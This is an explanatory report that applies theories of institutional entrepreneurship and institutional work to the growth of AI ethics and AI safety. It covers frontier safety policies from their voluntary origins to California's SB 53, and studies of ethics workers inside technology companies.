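# Institutional Entrepreneurship and the Building of AI Ethics and AI Safety

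## What an institutional entrepreneur is, and how one can exist

Institutional entrepreneurship, a concept from organizational sociology, covers the activities of people and organizations who have an interest in some institutional arrangement and use resources to create it or to change an existing one. The American sociologist Paul DiMaggio brought the term into the study of organizations in 1988, and researchers have since applied it to subjects as varied as French cooking, whale-watching and the European single market. An institutional entrepreneur need not start a business. Researchers have applied the term to Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) challenged the use of DDT and other pesticides.

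The concept is relevant to two young fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and the present harms of AI systems, while AI safety deals mainly with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Both fields now have their own jobs, funders, conferences and norms, which people had to create.

### Institutions, fields, legitimacy and subject positions

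In this literature, an institution is a rule, role or practice so established in some area of life that people take it for granted or face sanctions for departing from it. Queueing at a bus stop is an institution because few people ask why they do it, and others object when someone pushes in. The role of family doctor and the rule that a driver must hold a licence are also institutions. A particular hospital is an organization, not an institution in this sense.

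A field consists of the organizations and people who make up a recognizable area of activity and take account of one another. Health care, for example, includes hospitals, nursing schools, insurers, drug companies, regulators and patients' groups. In a mature field, the members know who leads and what counts as proper conduct. In an emerging field, they recognize a common interest but have few settled ways of dealing with one another.

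Legitimacy is the general perception that an actor or practice is proper and acceptable. Most people will take a pill from a pharmacist but refuse the same pill from a stranger. A subject position is a recognized identity in a field from which a person can act and be heard. For example, a pupil's parent can complain about homework at a school meeting, but a passer-by who makes the same complaint will be ignored. Some subject positions are job titles, and others, such as parent, are not. Any field has a limited number of these positions, and some come with more resources than others.

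### What DiMaggio added

Early institutional theorists wanted to know why organizations in the same field look so alike. They pointed to pressures to conform: laws and funders compel organizations, uncertain managers copy the leaders, and professional training teaches everyone the same standards. This account explains well why organizations grow more similar, but explains poorly why somebody breaks with the common pattern. *Institutional entrepreneurship*, a literature review by Smets and Reihlen, recounts that earlier work attributed such breaks to a shock from outside the field. A shock may explain why an old practice fell, but not who devised the new one or why the field settled on it rather than another.

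*The Coevolution of Institutional Entrepreneurship* (Pacheco, York and colleagues, 2010) traces DiMaggio's idea to a 1980 work by the Israeli sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt, who studied how whole civilizations change. *Collective action and cultural change* (Abrutyn, Van Ness and Taylor, 2016) reconstructs Eisenstadt's model. Max Weber had put charismatic leaders and the groups around them at the centre of historical change. Eisenstadt gave the group more weight than the leader, because a new vision outlives its founder only if others build it into offices and rules. One example is the priests and scribes of Judah, whom the Babylonians deported after destroying Jerusalem around 587 BCE. In exile they had no king to obey and no daily temple ritual to perform. They seem to have used that freedom to work out a religious order separate from the state, including a plan in the Book of Ezekiel for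 a temple apart from the palace.

DiMaggio applied the idea at the smaller scale of organizations and their fields. He argued that a new institution appears when "organized actors with sufficient resources" see it as a chance to realize interests that matter a great deal to them. Organization, resources and a perceived chance to realize those interests are separate conditions.

The actors must be organized. An association that speaks for a thousand patients who resent their doctors may be an institutional entrepreneur, but the same patients without an organization are not. Later researchers have applied the term to companies, government agencies, professional bodies and social movements, and also to single individuals.

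Institutional entrepreneurs need sufficient resources, which can include money, formal authority, contacts, expertise and standing. Hardy and Maguire, in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, a handbook chapter on the research, complain that studies are often vague about what the resources are and what the entrepreneurs do with them. An actor who lacks a resource can sometimes borrow it, for instance by persuading a legislature or a professional body to back the change. If the only evidence that a campaigner had sufficient resources is that the campaign won, this requirement explains nothing, so researchers have to identify the resources separately from the result.

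Institutional entrepreneurs must see an opportunity, which takes skill as well as luck. Jacques Delors, as president of the European Commission, pursued a monetary union that few European countries supported. He first proposed a single market, which European countries found easier to accept, and then used it to reach monetary union.

Finally, they must have interests that they value highly. Economists write about people who change property rights or laws for economic gain, while sociologists also allow for political and social motives. Pacheco and colleagues reviewed 141 articles and found that the two groups studied the same thing but hardly read each other's work.

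### The puzzle of embedded agency

The condition about interests raises a difficulty that theorists call the paradox of embedded agency. Institutions constrain what people in a field do, but they also shape what those people can imagine, what they want and who they take themselves to be. Somebody shaped in this way would presumably want roughly what the field already provides, so it is hard to explain how they could think of a different arrangement, let alone get others to adopt it.

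Hardy and Maguire describe the problem as a dilemma about position. To change a field deliberately, an actor needs an idea of something different, a reason to want it and the power to bring others along. Central actors, such as the largest firms, have the power, but present arrangements suit them and they rarely think of alternatives. Peripheral actors have more to gain from change, and they often have more ideas because the field's habits bind them less. However, they lack the money, contacts and authority to win support. Actors within a field do sometimes change it deliberately, which would be impossible if both descriptions always held, so at least one must have exceptions.

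Most proposed answers relax the assumption that a field puts the same pressure on all its members. Fields contain contradictions, and a person who lives with two incompatible ideas of proper conduct has grounds for questioning each of them. At one rape crisis centre, for example, people fought over whether its practices were feminist or therapeutic, and the dispute changed both the balance of power inside the centre and the services it offered.

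Contact with other fields has a similar effect, even on people at the centre of their own. The chefs who created nouvelle cuisine had honours from the French state and praise from the Michelin guide, but many had visited Japan and encountered a quite different way of cooking there. In Denmark, employees and consultants who had worked abroad or taken part in the feminist movement helped bring American diversity management into large organizations.

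Crises can also enable institutional entrepreneurship. A sudden failure or scandal exposes problems that people had learned to live with and makes unusual proposals easier to voice. The evidence is mixed, however. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued that uncertainty should follow institutional entrepreneurship rather than precede it, because a rational actor needs a fairly predictable setting to judge whether breaking the rules will be worthwhile. Hardy and Maguire leave the question open. They also note that an event counts as a crisis only once people interpret it as one, so a would-be entrepreneur can try to shape that interpretation.

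Some openings are short and planned. A field-configuring event is a conference, summit or similar gathering that changes who belongs to a field and what its members take for granted. People who seldom meet are in one place, the normal rules about who may speak or circulate a document relax for a few days, and drafts pass quickly between groups. Large meetings do not always have this effect. A study of two decades of United Nations climate negotiations found that a process people had hoped would bring change ended up keeping the field as it was.

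Institutional entrepreneurs have the most room in emerging fields, which have few settled rules to break and no dominant organizations to punish the attempt. But Smets and Reihlen fairly object that actors are hardly embedded where institutions are weak, so these cases do little to explain how embedded actors can change their institutions. The large accounting firms that tried to win acceptance for combining accountancy with other professions in a single firm are a harder test, and their case suggests that embeddedness is a matter of degree. They were at the centre of an old and heavily regulated field, but they served global clients across several other fields, trained their own staff and were big enough to withstand some pressure from regulators. They had also come to see their own performance as falling short.

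### HIV/AIDS treatment advocacy in Canada

The objection leaves open how an actor with little money can get others to agree in an emerging field. Maguire, Hardy and Lawrence answered this question in *Institutional Entrepreneurship in Emerging Fields* (2004) by studying Canadian patients and drug companies.

AIDS appeared in North America in 1981, and for years doctors could neither explain nor treat it, which upset the usual relation between expert and patient. By the early 1990s activists were attacking companies that developed drugs without listening to them. One company employee recalled the fear that campaigners would "chain themselves to our doors". Some companies consulted some patients, but informally and without fixed terms. In October 1995 one company called a meeting about having its own advisory board. Community members came to prefer a single national body to advise the whole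 industry, and in February 1997 they launched the Canadian Treatment Advocates Council with funding from eight companies. The researchers judged that by 2000 it had become unthinkable for a company to try to bring a new HIV/AIDS treatment to market without first consulting the community.

The researchers held 29 interviews, observed meetings and read minutes, letters and newsletters. To find the entrepreneurs, they listed ten activities and roles that had helped to create the council, and identified 77 people who had taken on at least one. They then left out anyone with only one or two, which reduced the list to 29 people (a separate count from the interviews). Two of these stood out, one with ten activities and the other with eight. Four people described themselves as instrumental, but other interviewees named only two, whom the researchers call Roberts and Turner.

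Neither worked for a drug company or the government, but they held a subject position that both the companies and the patient community accepted. They were gay, HIV-positive and unpaid, and they held senior posts in organizations of people living with AIDS, all of which gave them credibility with patients. They also presented themselves as "treatment advocates", a newer identity than "activist", for people who knew the medicine and were willing to work with industry. The companies had the money, and the community had the credibility and the political access. No one in this young field controlled all of these resources, so a person who could reach both groups needed little wealth of their own. The position was not enough by itself, though. The study compared the 29 people on nine characteristics that conferred legitimacy, and one person besides Roberts had all nine but took part in only four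 of the ten activities.

Roberts and Turner first used their position for theorization, which means explaining what is wrong with present practice and why a new practice would fix it. They made a different case to each audience. They told companies that one board would cost less than ten, advocates in fragile health that it would save them from overwork, and the wider community that it would choose its own representatives instead of leaving companies to pick them. Where argument failed, they bargained. At a meeting in spring 1996, those present rejected the draft structure after about half an hour. Turner wanted a seat for each of the ten provinces and, expecting the big-city organizations to object, offered the groups in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver a guaranteed seat each in return. The term "field-configuring event" came into use only after the study, but the 1996 meetings fit it reasonably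 well.

They then tied the new practice to other people's routines and values. Each funding company got a permanent liaison team, and company staff began routinely sending draft patient booklets to the council. The council also joined government consultations on drug approval. It produced annual reports and audited accounts for the companies. Its newsletters, written for a community that distrusted closeness to industry, carried reports and photographs of protest.

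Maguire and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one case and that the disease is unusual. They also had personal ties to the case. One of them had helped to found a large HIV/AIDS fundraising organization, and another had facilitated pivotal early meetings between companies and patients. Their contrast with mature fields relies on cases published by other scholars, so it is more a plausible comparison than a test.

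### Success, motives and who keeps the gains

Definitions differ on whether an actor must succeed to count as an institutional entrepreneur. Hardy and Maguire define institutional entrepreneurship by what actors do, but reserve "institutional entrepreneurs" for those whom people hold responsible for new or changed institutions, which tends to favor actors who succeed. Defining the entrepreneur by activity is more useful because it lets researchers compare successful and failed attempts. Under this definition, the accounting firms qualify even though the state eventually ended their experiment by law. Studies of failure remain scarce, so it is hard to tell which tactics cause success and which are just as common among actors who fail.

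An institutional entrepreneur does not need good motives either. Smets and Reihlen mention investment banks that hired former regulators, placed loyal employees in political posts and helped make financial deregulation respectable. In an older example, from Judah before the exile, the high priest under King Josiah said he had found a lost scroll of the laws of Moses. According to Abrutyn and colleagues, many scholars think the scroll's supporters had composed it not long before.

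Even a well-meant change leaves some groups worse off. As the Canadian council became the main channel to industry on treatment issues, the Canadian AIDS Society's ties with the companies weakened, and freelance advocates and the organizations that provided services to people with AIDS lost theirs almost entirely. Outsiders who start a change also don't necessarily end up in charge of it. In American broadcasting, fringe companies introduced new practices, the dominant companies adopted them, and the practices became the conventions of the field. Hardy and Maguire think dominant actors usually give some ground, adopt the new practice and keep their dominance.

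## Institutional work, and how a voluntary AI safety policy became a rule

Critics object that research on institutional entrepreneurship turns the history of a change into the story of a hero. Researchers usually start with a successful change, look back for whoever seems most responsible, and then credit that person with unusual foresight. Hardy and Maguire quote the organization theorist Renate Meyer's 2006 complaint that studies gave institutional entrepreneurs "qualities 'normal' actors do not possess". Aldrich (2011) gives a remedy in the subtitle of *Heroes, Villains, and Fools*, "Institutional Entrepreneurship, NOT Institutional Entrepreneurs".

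Two papers that Wright and Zammuto published in 2013 show how much an explanation depends on the researcher's choice of focus. Both explain how English county cricket came to accept a new format. One concentrates on Colonel Rait-Kerr, names him more than fifty times, and describes other people completing his project after he died. The other never mentions him and follows a struggle among central, peripheral and marginal organizations over a longer period.

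Even when a change does have a hero, the result may not be what the hero wanted. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, ten years after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and eight years after her death. In that decade, scientists, lawyers, officials and manufacturers wrote many texts and rebuttals. Hardy and Maguire say that these writers changed and sometimes subverted the meaning of her argument in ways she never intended.

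The large Canadian accounting firms had the opposite trouble, because they got what they wanted and then lost it. *Theorizing Change* (Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings, 2002) follows the profession in Alberta from 1977 to 1997, while the largest firms added consulting, financial advice and legal services to their accounting work. The firms acted first, but the provincial and national accountants' associations made the case to the rest of the profession. Early discussion treated the new services as interesting but named no problem they would solve, and members were indifferent. Later reports described a profession under threat. They also defined accountants by their objectivity, service and expertise instead of their knowledge of accounts, so that a firm offering many kinds of advice looked like a continuation of the old profession. By 1997 both associations had endorsed the new kind of firm.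 A law later ended the experiment, so a study of institutional entrepreneurs that stopped in 1997 would have recorded it as a success.

### Lawrence and Suddaby's reply

Lawrence and Suddaby's *Institutions and Institutional Work* (2006) proposed a wider subject, institutional work, which it defined as purposeful action by people or organizations "aimed at creating, maintaining and disrupting institutions". The sociologist Frank Dobbin explained in his review *Institutional Work* (2010) that the concept is about action and effort, so work that fails or has unintended consequences still counts.

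The definition also includes people who would not usually be called entrepreneurs, such as a clerk who helps maintain an institution by sending back an incomplete form. Lawrence, Suddaby and Leca (2009) describe much institutional work as "nearly invisible and often mundane" in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the concept. They wanted to avoid treating people either as "cultural dopes" who only follow rules or as "hypermuscular" founders. Clegg's *The state, power, and agency* likewise argues that social order is fragile and depends on much ordinary repair.

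Lawrence and Suddaby based their list of types of institutional work on studies published in three leading journals between 1990 and 2005. The list has nine ways of creating institutions, six of maintaining them and three of disrupting them.

| Aim | Type | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | Advocacy | Mobilize political and regulatory support |
| | Defining | Write rules that set categories, boundaries or status |
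| | Vesting | Create rules that confer property rights |
| | Constructing identities | Establish a role, such as "treatment advocate" |
| | Changing normative associations | Attach a practice to different moral values |
| | Constructing normative networks | Form a group whose members hold one another to a practice |
| | Mimicry | Model a new practice on one that people already accept |
| | Theorizing | Explain what is wrong and why a new practice would fix it |
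| | Educating | Teach the skills that a new practice needs |
| Maintaining | Enabling work | Provide supporting rules, officials or money |
| | Policing | Monitor, audit and enforce |
| | Deterring | Threaten people who might depart from the practice |
| | Valorizing and demonizing | Hold up good and bad examples in public |
| | Mythologizing | Tell stories about the past that support the institution |
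| | Embedding and routinizing | Build the practice into daily routines |
| Disrupting | Disconnecting sanctions | Remove the rewards or penalties behind a practice |
| | Disassociating moral foundations | Argue that a practice is no longer right in its setting |
| | Undermining assumptions and beliefs | Make it seem less risky to do things differently |

The idea spread quickly. Gidley and Palmer's *Institutional Work* (2021) reviewed 452 articles from 185 journals. The word "maintaining" appeared in 44 titles, "creating" in 28 and "disrupting" in 12, although Lawrence and Suddaby had found few descriptions of maintaining in 2006. Researchers had begun to study the people who maintain institutions, whom stories about founders leave out.

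### From a company's policy to a statute

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers began publishing these policies in 2023. By 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish one, and they had strong reasons to adopt one in the European Union. This report applies Lawrence and Suddaby's labels to the history of these policies below, though the companies, legislators and researchers involved did not use them.

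Much of the theorizing came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At the time it was called ARC Evals and was part of another organization. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a forum post by the group, it had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. It reasoned that developers keep building more capable models, and that protections good enough for one model may fail for the next. A developer should therefore state in advance how much capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. It should then test its models as they improve. If a model approaches the limit before better protections are ready, the developer should stop until they are.

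Another post, *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, gave reasons that could appeal to different readers. It argued that commitments by one laboratory would make it easier for others to act well and would help outsiders predict what a laboratory would do. It added that even people who think the risk is very small could agree on which warning signs should lead to a pause. The Canadian AIDS advocates had also made a different case to each audience.

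Defining came next, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety policy on 19 September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that Anthropic developed it with METR, which published its own general proposal later that month. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set stricter security and deployment requirements for the higher ones. In a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet those requirements. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what any such policy should cover, including accountability. It recommended that outsiders be able to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments, and that the developer not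 change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

Anthropic also used mimicry. It modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Researchers similarly borrowed the "safety case" from aviation and nuclear power, where operators write a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Greenwood and colleagues use "mimicry" in its more ordinary sense, to mean organizations copying others they admire. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this too, publishing the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, respectively. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* notes that companies gave their versions different names.

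Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) had critics from the start, and their supporters began to promote them publicly. The British government promoted "responsible capability scaling" before it hosted an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and Anthropic said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a general pause in AI development had no coherent policy, whereas tests that decide whether a company may continue were a concrete first step. He thought the policies could "live or die" on public support. A rival post was titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

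In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In Lawrence and Suddaby's terms, the governments and companies were constructing a normative network, because each company now had peers that had made the same promises. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published a framework or a draft in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

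Legislators next put state authority behind a practice that had rested on promises. Lawrence and Suddaby's term "vesting" fits this step imperfectly, because they had property rights in mind, while AI laws mostly assign duties to companies and powers to officials. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply, and one of its commitments is to adopt a safety and security framework. Companies that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

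California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The legislature's reasons appear in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules for testing whether AI systems comply with regulations. Legislators found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. This is theorizing again, but the problem in 2025 was that some companies did not report properly on a practice that others had established, whereas in 2023 it was that nobody had agreed when to stop. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

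Policing began before the laws did. METR tracked which companies had published policies, and outside researchers compared and graded them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does. Dansou and Langley (2012), in *Institutional Work and the Notion of Test*, observe that people often monitor a standard's use while promoting it, so the work of creating an institution overlaps with the work of maintaining it. METR and the other researchers could embarrass a company but not punish it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

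Meanwhile, the companies were loosening their own commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and warned that without fixed thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify stopping.

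Anthropic's argument fits what Lawrence and Suddaby call disassociating moral foundations. In 2023 a company showed responsibility by promising to stop, and by 2026 Anthropic was arguing that stopping unilaterally could make the world less safe. SB 53 allows this kind of revision. A company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within thirty days, but it still chooses its own thresholds. In 2026, therefore, large developers in California must have a policy and follow it, but the law does not require the policy to include a promise to stop.

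### What a story about one founder would miss

Anthropic was one of several actors that helped turn a voluntary safety policy into a rule, rather than the sole institutional entrepreneur. It published first, urged others to follow and publicly endorsed SB 53, which required something the company was already doing. But in October 2023, weeks after Anthropic published its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, attributed the proposal to ARC Evals and only "a version" of it to Anthropic. Neither organization could have set the Seoul deadline, which needed governments, or imposed the penalties, which needed legislatures. *Making it work*, Federspiel's study of Danish local government, borrows a phrase from earlier research that fits this case well: the "collective yet uncoordinated actions of distributed actors".

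Companies still had to publish policies after Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, because the duty no longer came from Anthropic. This would also be hard to explain with a story centered on a founder. If the practice had depended on Anthropic's example, the retreat should have damaged it badly.

The result also differs from what METR intended, much as the outcome for DDT differed from what Carson intended. METR wanted adoption of a policy to be a reliable signal that a developer would recognize when it had become too dangerous to continue, and would react appropriately. Legislators made the document compulsory without requiring a stopping point. The stopping point was the central element of METR's idea, and it was already weakening when SB 53 passed. An account that ended there would miss this and count the idea as a success.

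### Do the labels explain the spread?

Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019) argue in *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* that institutional theory has become too broad. They find so many definitions of "institution" that the word can cover anything from a handshake to a corporation, and they warn that researchers who use such concepts end up "relabeling" events without "explaining" them. Spicer considers himself an institutional theorist.

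Alvesson and colleagues ask how institutional work can include disrupting procedures if its core idea is establishing them. They suggest calling disruption "institutional unwork." They also object to Lawrence and Suddaby's claim that constructing identities, a form of institutional work, is central to creating institutions. Alvesson and colleagues say this is circular, because replacing the terms with their definitions amounts to saying that establishing procedures is central to establishing procedures.

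The criticism about disruption is weaker than the one about circularity, because a theory of how people affect institutions can reasonably include attacks on them. It is circular to say that frontier safety policies spread because people did creating work, since creating work means doing the things that create institutions. The labels can also depend on what the researcher takes the institution to be. The third version of Anthropic's policy maintained the institution if that means the practice of publishing a policy, but disrupted it if that means the promise to stop at a threshold.

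Comparing outcomes is a better test. In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would also have required developers to write safety protocols. Its supporters theorized, defined and advocated much as SB 53's did a year later, but the governor vetoed SB 1047. It would have required more, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it met stronger opposition from industry. These differences probably explain the veto, since supporters of both bills did the same kinds of institutional work. Gidley and Palmer describe a similar result from a study that attributed Uber's failure to change the Dutch taxi market to when and where the company did its institutional work, not to what it did or how.

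Greenwood and colleagues do better because their claims could turn out to be false. They argue that people stay indifferent to a new practice until someone names a problem it would solve. They also expect companies in commercial settings to copy successful leaders, while professions need to see that a change fits their values. Frontier safety policies fit the first claim. METR named a problem at the start, and the idea reached a statute in about two years, while the accountants took almost twenty years to endorse their new practice. But an emerging field with a few large companies may move faster for many other reasons.

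A dated public promise looks like a stronger cause than imitation, at least for the six companies. Anthropic's policy had been public for seventeen months before they published theirs, all in the month of the Seoul deadline. The ease of committing probably helped, since each company wrote its own thresholds and could revise them later. Some companies may also have hoped that a voluntary policy would prevent stricter laws. The published documents don't show how much each of these reasons mattered. Finding out would take interviews and internal records of the kind that Maguire and colleagues collected in Canada.

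## AI ethics: a new field and its advocates inside technology companies

AI ethics became a recognizable field several years before any company published a frontier safety policy. In December 2014 the researchers Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, alongside a large AI conference in Montreal. The workshop grew into a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met at New York University in February 2018. There Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests of three companies' programs for classifying gender from photographs. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The conference fits the term "field-configuring event" because it gave computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists who had worked on these problems separately a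 shared place to publish and a name for their work.

Research institutes appeared in the same years, often with help from the industry they studied. Data & Society opened in 2014 with initial funding from Microsoft, where its founder, danah boyd, was a researcher. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google started the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. These founders worked in companies while also taking part in academic or public debate. Contact with a second field is one of the usual answers to the puzzle of embedded agency.

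*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) dates most technology companies' active engagement with AI ethics to 2018. Public trust in the industry was falling. Google published its AI principles that June, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage. By 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues had counted 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Companies also hired social scientists and engineers to put their principles into practice, and released free software for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently.

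Gebru was one of these hires. She led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. A few months later FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. She no longer had access to Google's systems and staff, but she could publish without an employer's approval. Her reputation probably made the move possible, and few ethics employees could expect foundations to fund their own institutes.

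### Decoupling and ethics washing

Decoupling is a gap between an organization's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. If a factory requires helmets and nobody wears them, policy and practice are decoupled. If everyone wears a helmet but most injuries are to hands, the workers follow the policy and still get hurt, which sociologists call means-ends decoupling.

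Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that the second form was becoming more common. Public scrutiny makes it embarrassing for organizations to ignore their own policies, so they carry them out, but often in areas where the results are hard to measure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes AI ethics as a likely case, since people disagree about what a fair model is and how to test for one.

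Critics of the companies accuse them of "ethics washing", which means inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to protect a reputation. This charge adds a motive to decoupling, which is only a gap between policy and practice. Such a gap can exist without that motive, for example because the people responsible for the policy have no power to enforce it.

### The ethics entrepreneurs

Ali and colleagues studied the daily work of AI ethics advocates inside technology companies. They apply DiMaggio's concept of institutional entrepreneurship, quote his 1988 definition and call the workers "ethics entrepreneurs". The lead author interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The team also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

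Most interviewees said that colleagues were friendly and willing to help. But senior managers rarely gave the interviewees money, staff or the right to stop a product. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed launches. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced around launches because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms.

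Product launches were the first barrier. Product managers controlled the time and the budget, and senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would have meant missing the date. The interviewees therefore tried to get involved earlier and to present ethics as product quality. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This is theorization on a small scale, because she attached an unfamiliar practice to a goal that everyone in the company already accepted.

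Metrics were another obstacle. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, a main number such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on raising it. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving engagement unchecked than by slowing it down, and he never saw any while he was there. Engineers who received fairness software wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor the research specified one.

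Frequent reorganizations were the third barrier. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganizations are a nuisance for most employees, but each one could undo months of work for ethics workers, who had no formal authority and relied on people who knew and trusted them.

Because little of the process was formal, people who spoke up bore the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work, and many interviewees mentioned Gebru. The complaint has since spread to AI safety. Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety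 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

The sample is small, and fear affected who took part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The people with the most to lose may have stayed silent, which would make the study understate the risk, but people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The researchers observed public events, so their account of life inside the companies relies on interviews. One of the four authors worked at Google. As a rough check, the researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

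### Minimum viable ethics

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked whether the workers' new practices had become established and, separately, whether those practices changed any products. They interviewed 26 people in the United States, from eight companies, between February and July 2023. They too treat the workers as institutional entrepreneurs.

On the first question, they found real progress at the more advanced companies. Product teams there had to pass a responsible AI review before release, just as they had to pass privacy and security reviews. They also had to submit documents such as risk assessments and fairness test results, which senior managers sometimes read closely enough to ask whether the team had picked flattering data. Some of these reviews had been voluntary at first, and one worker recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part.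 They became compulsory once senior managers backed them.

The technical side developed in a similar way. An ethics team would try a measurement on a single product and, if it proved useful, build it into software that the whole company used. At some companies, engineers testing a product change could then see its effects on fairness and on the business side by side. Inside these companies, the reviews and measurements were institutions in the sociological sense, because people expected them and could not easily skip them.

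The effect on products was much weaker. One scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so this is a clear case of means-ends decoupling. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay a launch or remove a feature. Several interviewees had come to think that their job was to supply information and leave the decisions to product managers.

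Ethics workers could persuade product teams by arguing that a law required a change or soon would, that the change would improve the product, or that it would end a public scandal. The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to release. Minimum viable ethics covers little beyond the problems that worry regulators, affect many customers or reach the newspapers. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because it made up too small a share of posts to change the product team's main metrics. Another interviewee said that work on explaining decisions to users lost priority when the team's goals shifted to legal compliance.

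The product argument can also lead to bad decisions. One interviewee pointed out that blocking every output containing certain identity terms lowers the company's risk of embarrassment, but also erases the people those terms describe.

Ahlawat and colleagues had a sample as small as the earlier one, and they did not interview legal or policy staff, who may have had more influence. Many participants admitted that they did not know how product teams reached their final decisions, so the finding of weak impact partly reflects how little ethics workers could see.

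### The teams in 2025 and 2026

Both sets of interviews date from around the time technology companies were cutting jobs in 2022 and 2023. Several people in the second study lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews. At one company, a volunteer informally took on part of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off.

But the jobs did not disappear. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published up to August 2025. The early ones mostly describe individuals who improvised, while those since 2023 describe specialist posts, regular fairness tests and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. Some of this change may come from sampling, since researchers can find ethics specialists more easily once companies have created the job title. A follow-up by the researcher Vaast is stronger evidence because it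 covered the same 26 practitioners in 2023 as in 2020. They reported that the people around them took AI ethics more seriously.

Priorities changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put responsible AI behind other development work. Responsible AI teams are short of staff, and jobs dealing with design, users and policy are often insecure. Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the two studies above, since 106 studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

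Developers can be indifferent even to a well-supported program. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an effort to improve one technology organization's checklists, templates and audits. It found that the more pressing problem was that many developers felt no connection to such tools and resisted using them. The paper warns against generalizing from a single organization.

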